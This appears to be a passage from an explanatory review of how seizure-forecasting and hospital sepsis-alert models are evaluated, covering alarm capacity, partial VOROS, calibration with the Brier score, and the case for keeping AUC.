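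The harm from a missed seizure also depends on what the forecast encouraged the patient to do. Respondents to the Epilepsy Foundation's survey said that a low-risk forecast might let them drive or play sports. A seizure while driving is far worse than one at home, so a wrong low-risk forecast could be worse than no forecast. *User experience of a seizure risk forecasting app* treats it as an open question whether forecasts can reduce fear without encouraging people to take dangerous risks.

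### When staff cannot answer every alarm

A false alarm on a hospital ward can also keep another patient from being checked in time. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, using records of 85,160 patient encounters at eight New York-Presbyterian hospitals. In the simulation, one physician assistant covers 200 patients during an eight-hour shift but can check only some of them. For a patient without an alert, the assistant has a 10% chance of being asked to do a check, for example by a colleague. An alert raises the chance to 60%. If there are more requests than the assistant can handle, the patients to check are chosen at random.

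When the assistant can't make every requested check, a more sensitive threshold can find fewer cases. At one setting in the study, the software flags 20% of patients, including 66% of those about to develop sepsis. The chance of a request is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.43 for a patient about to develop sepsis and 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20 for patients overall, so each requested check is 2.15 times as likely to find sepsis as a check on a random patient. At a more sensitive setting, the software flags 40% of patients, including 78% of those about to develop sepsis, and the ratio drops to 1.63. The two settings produce about 40 and 60 requests per shift. If the assistant can make only 20 checks per shift, the more sensitive setting finds about a quarter fewer cases.

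The same effect can reverse the ranking of two models. Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.826, and a model that Chan and colleagues trained had an AUC of 0.806. They ran each at its best threshold on 8,000 random groups of 200 patients. When capacity was limited to 10 to 30 checks per shift, the model with the lower AUC found 13.1% more cases on average and up to 22.8% more. It was better at identifying cases among the few patients with the highest scores. When capacity was scarce, the best thresholds flagged only 8% of patients with Epic's model and 4.6% with the other, and the AUC gives no special weight to that part of the curve.

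The size of the advantage is uncertain. The 10% and 60% came from consulting a clinician at the hospital, not from measured behaviour, and an experienced assistant would probably not choose patients at random. Chan and colleagues also simulated an assistant who prioritises patients with high scores, but only to test their choice of threshold, not to compare models. They present their own model as an illustration and do not recommend it for clinical use.

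A hospital can decide how many alerts it can handle before choosing a threshold. *From Sentiment to Signal* gives an illustrative calculation for a 20-bed intensive care unit that scores each patient six times a day, for a total of 120 daily scores. If staff will accept at most two alerts a day and want at least one in three to be useful, the software can flag no more than 1.7% of scores, and its PPV must be at least 33%. The paper proposes agreeing on these limits before training the model.

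### Limits drawn on the ROC curve

Ratigan and colleagues build both kinds of limit into one measure. They start from the ROC plot and remove every point that breaks a limit on PPV or on the total number of alerts. Suppose a test set has 100 patients who deteriorate and 900 who don't, and the hospital wants a PPV of at least 50% and no more than 100 alerts. A threshold with 50% sensitivity and a false-positive fraction of 5% gives 50 correct alerts and 45 false ones, so it meets both limits. A threshold with 70% sensitivity and a false-positive fraction of 10% gives 70 correct alerts and 90 false ones, which breaks both.

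The next step is to choose a ratio between the costs of a false alarm and a missed event. On the ROC plot, all points with the same total cost lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the cost ratio and on how common the event is. The model's score is the share of the permitted region that costs more than the model's best permitted threshold. Averaging this score over a range of plausible cost ratios gives the partial VOROS (volume over the ROC surface), which runs from 0 to 1. Higher values are better.

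A reanalysis used partial VOROS to compare three hospital warning scores (NEWS, its successor NEWS2, and the Rothman Index) from published ROC curves based on 362,926 stays in Connecticut. The original study had concluded that NEWS outperformed the other two. By partial VOROS, NEWS was best only if staff could respond to alerts on more than 5% of cases. With less capacity, NEWS2 was best under a strict PPV limit and the Rothman Index was best under a looser one.

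Partial VOROS did less to improve the choice between newly trained models. Ratigan and colleagues used four measures to choose models that predict death in hospital, on two datasets and under two sets of limits. The models chosen by partial VOROS had the lowest cost every time, but at least one simpler measure always tied with it. On one dataset, some of the chosen models met the limits in the data used for selection but not in the test data. For example, one had a PPV of 44% when the limit was 50%.

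Its capacity limit also applies to the test set as a whole. A ward might cope with 100 alerts spread over a month but not with 30 of them in one night.

### Alarms that prevent the event

A correct alarm can be counted as false if it prompts treatment that prevents the seizure. Suppose a patient would have ten seizures without treatment, and a predictor warns of eight of them and also raises eight false alarms. Its sensitivity is 80% and its PPV is 50%. The patient then starts taking a fast-acting drug after each alarm, which prevents four of the eight seizures. There are now six seizures on record, four with a warning, and 16 alarms, 12 with no seizure. Sensitivity has dropped to 67% and PPV to 25%, although the predictor is the same and the patient is better off. If the drug prevented all eight seizures, both figures would be zero.

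Running the system silently avoids this, as NeuroVista did before it turned on the warning lights, but a silent test can't show whether the warnings help. A trial could do both by showing patients a random half of the alarms and hiding the rest. The hidden alarms would give the predictor's true PPV, and the difference in seizures after shown and hidden alarms would show the benefit of warning. However, the trial would also withhold warnings from people who might need them.

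### Two algorithms with the same false alarms

Some false alarms may come at times when a seizure was likely but did not happen. *Coherent False Seizure Prediction in Epilepsy, Coincidence or Providence?* looked for signs of this by running two very different algorithms on the same recordings, which came from eight people and four dogs. One algorithm calculated features chosen by experts, such as power in different frequency bands, and fed them to a small neural network. The other was a larger network that worked directly on the raw signal.

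The two algorithms were often wrong about the same ten-minute clips, which would seldom happen if the false predictions came from quirks of each algorithm. The researchers calculated a correlation between the two sets of errors, giving more weight to clips that at least one algorithm got badly wrong, and it was above 0.5 in seven of the 12 individuals. In one patient, both algorithms gave false predictions from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. on the same day. For one dog, removing the clips that one algorithm had got wrong raised the other's AUC, while removing the same number at random barely changed it.

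The researchers tested the correlations against randomly shuffled predictions. Shuffling removes the slow drifts that can make two unrelated signals appear to move together, so this test overstates the significance of the correlations. But chance drifts would produce negative correlations about as often as positive ones, and hardly any were negative.

The paper offers two explanations. The first is a "proictal" state, in which the brain is more likely than usual to have a seizure but may return to normal without one. If such periods were labelled inter-event, a correct reading of the EEG would count as an error. The second is that both algorithms learned from the same limited recordings. If the training data contained little of some harmless brain state, such as an unusual kind of sleep, both could mistake it for an approaching seizure.

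Shared errors are consistent with both explanations, so they can't be used to choose between them. One patient's shared errors followed a daily rhythm, which could mean that seizure risk rose at certain hours or that both algorithms were responding to sleep. The researchers suggest stimulating the brain electrically or magnetically to see whether it is more excitable during such periods. It would be simpler to check whether seizures follow shared false alarms more often than they follow other times. Without such evidence, a developer could describe any false alarm as a period of high risk.

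### Calibration and the Brier score

If risk can rise without a seizure following, a system can report a probability instead of an alarm. Its forecasts are calibrated if seizures happen as often as predicted, for example after 40% of the forecasts that give a 40% chance. *Seizure Diaries and Forecasting With Wearables* notes that researchers can then score the probabilities instead of only counting hits and misses.

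The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a patient has seizures on 10 of 100 days. One forecaster gives a 10% risk every day. Two others identify the same 20 high-risk days, on which 8 of the 10 seizures occur, but give different probabilities.

| | Constant | Calibrated | Overconfident |
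|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast on the 20 high-risk days | 10% | 40% | 90% |
| Forecast on the other 80 days | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Seizures caught by an alarm on high-risk days | – | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| False alarms in 100 days | – | 12 | 12 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.068 | 0.118 |

The last two forecasters have the same AUC, sensitivity and false-alarm rate, but the overconfident one has a worse Brier score than the forecaster who gives the same number every day. A patient who cancels trips only when the risk is above 50% would cancel on 20 days because of the overconfident forecasts, although the real risk on those days was 40%.

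The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated but useless. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* about weather forecasts that always give the long-run average. They also explain that AUC can't reveal poor calibration because it measures how well a model would do if its probabilities had already been corrected.

Balanced training data are a common cause of wrong probabilities. If half of the training windows are pre-event, the model's probabilities apply to a patient who spends half the time in the run-up to an event. Multiplying the model's odds by the true odds of a pre-event window corrects them. For example, a score of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. If 1% of real windows are pre-event, the true odds are 1 to 99, so the corrected odds are 4 to 99, a probability of 3.9%. The correction assumes that each kind of window looks the same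 in training as in use, which is untrue if researchers have hand-picked the comparison samples.

With a calibrated forecast, each user can decide when to act by weighing the harm of an unprotected seizure against that of a needless precaution. If the seizure is 20 times as bad, the patient should take the precaution whenever the risk is above 4.8%. The same patient might use a lower threshold before swimming and a higher one before a day at a desk, with no change to the model. Flores and colleagues add that a model needs good calibration only around the probabilities at which people will act.

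The Brier score has its own weaknesses. When events are rare, even a constant forecast scores well. If 0.2% of windows are pre-event, a constant forecast of 0.2% scores 0.002. Researchers therefore often report the improvement over the constant forecast, which in the table is 25% for the calibrated forecaster. Calibration is also hard to check with few events. Eight seizures on 20 high-risk days are compatible with a true risk from 19% to 64%, even if the days are independent. Finally, some devices need a yes-or-no decision. *Prediction of Seizure Recurrence. A Note of Caution* points out that software controlling a brain stimulator will probably reduce the forecast to one, and then sensitivity and false alarms matter again.

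### The case for keeping AUC

Any measure of alarm burden or the harm from errors requires choices that a researcher may be unable to make at an early stage. The same EEG model might later control a stimulator or send a message to a phone, and the tolerable false-alarm rates for those uses are very different. AUC lets researchers compare models before anyone has chosen the response, the threshold or the rules for merging flags. If one model's ROC curve is above another's at every point, it has the higher AUC and is at least as good however missed events are weighed against false alarms, so the choice between the models doesn't depend on the missing details.

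Chan and colleagues see the appeal of this for a hospital network whose units differ in capacity, but they show that it can fail when the curves cross, which can be checked by plotting them. In their model, the best thresholds cover the whole curve only if staff never check a patient without an alert and capacity can take any value up to the number of checks needed if every patient were flagged.

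AUC also distinguishes a poor model from a poorly chosen threshold. In Korshunova and colleagues' reanalysis of the 2014 seizure contest, one classifier would have looked worthless on one dog if judged by an alarm test alone, but its AUC matched another classifier's and it needed only a different threshold.

The other argument for AUC applies when events are few. Suppose two models each catch four of a patient's five seizures with the same number of false alarms. Before the fifth seizure, the first model's score is just below the alarm threshold and higher than 95% of inter-event scores, while the second model's is higher than only 40%. The alarm counts don't show this difference, but AUC does. With one score per seizure, the fifth seizure adds 0.11 more to the first model's AUC than to the second's. A researcher deciding which model to develop further would want to know this.

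Extra detail does not increase the number of seizures in the evaluation. With five independent seizures and plenty of inter-event recording, the AUC of a model that performs no better than chance has a standard deviation of 0.13, so about one such model in six would score above 0.63.
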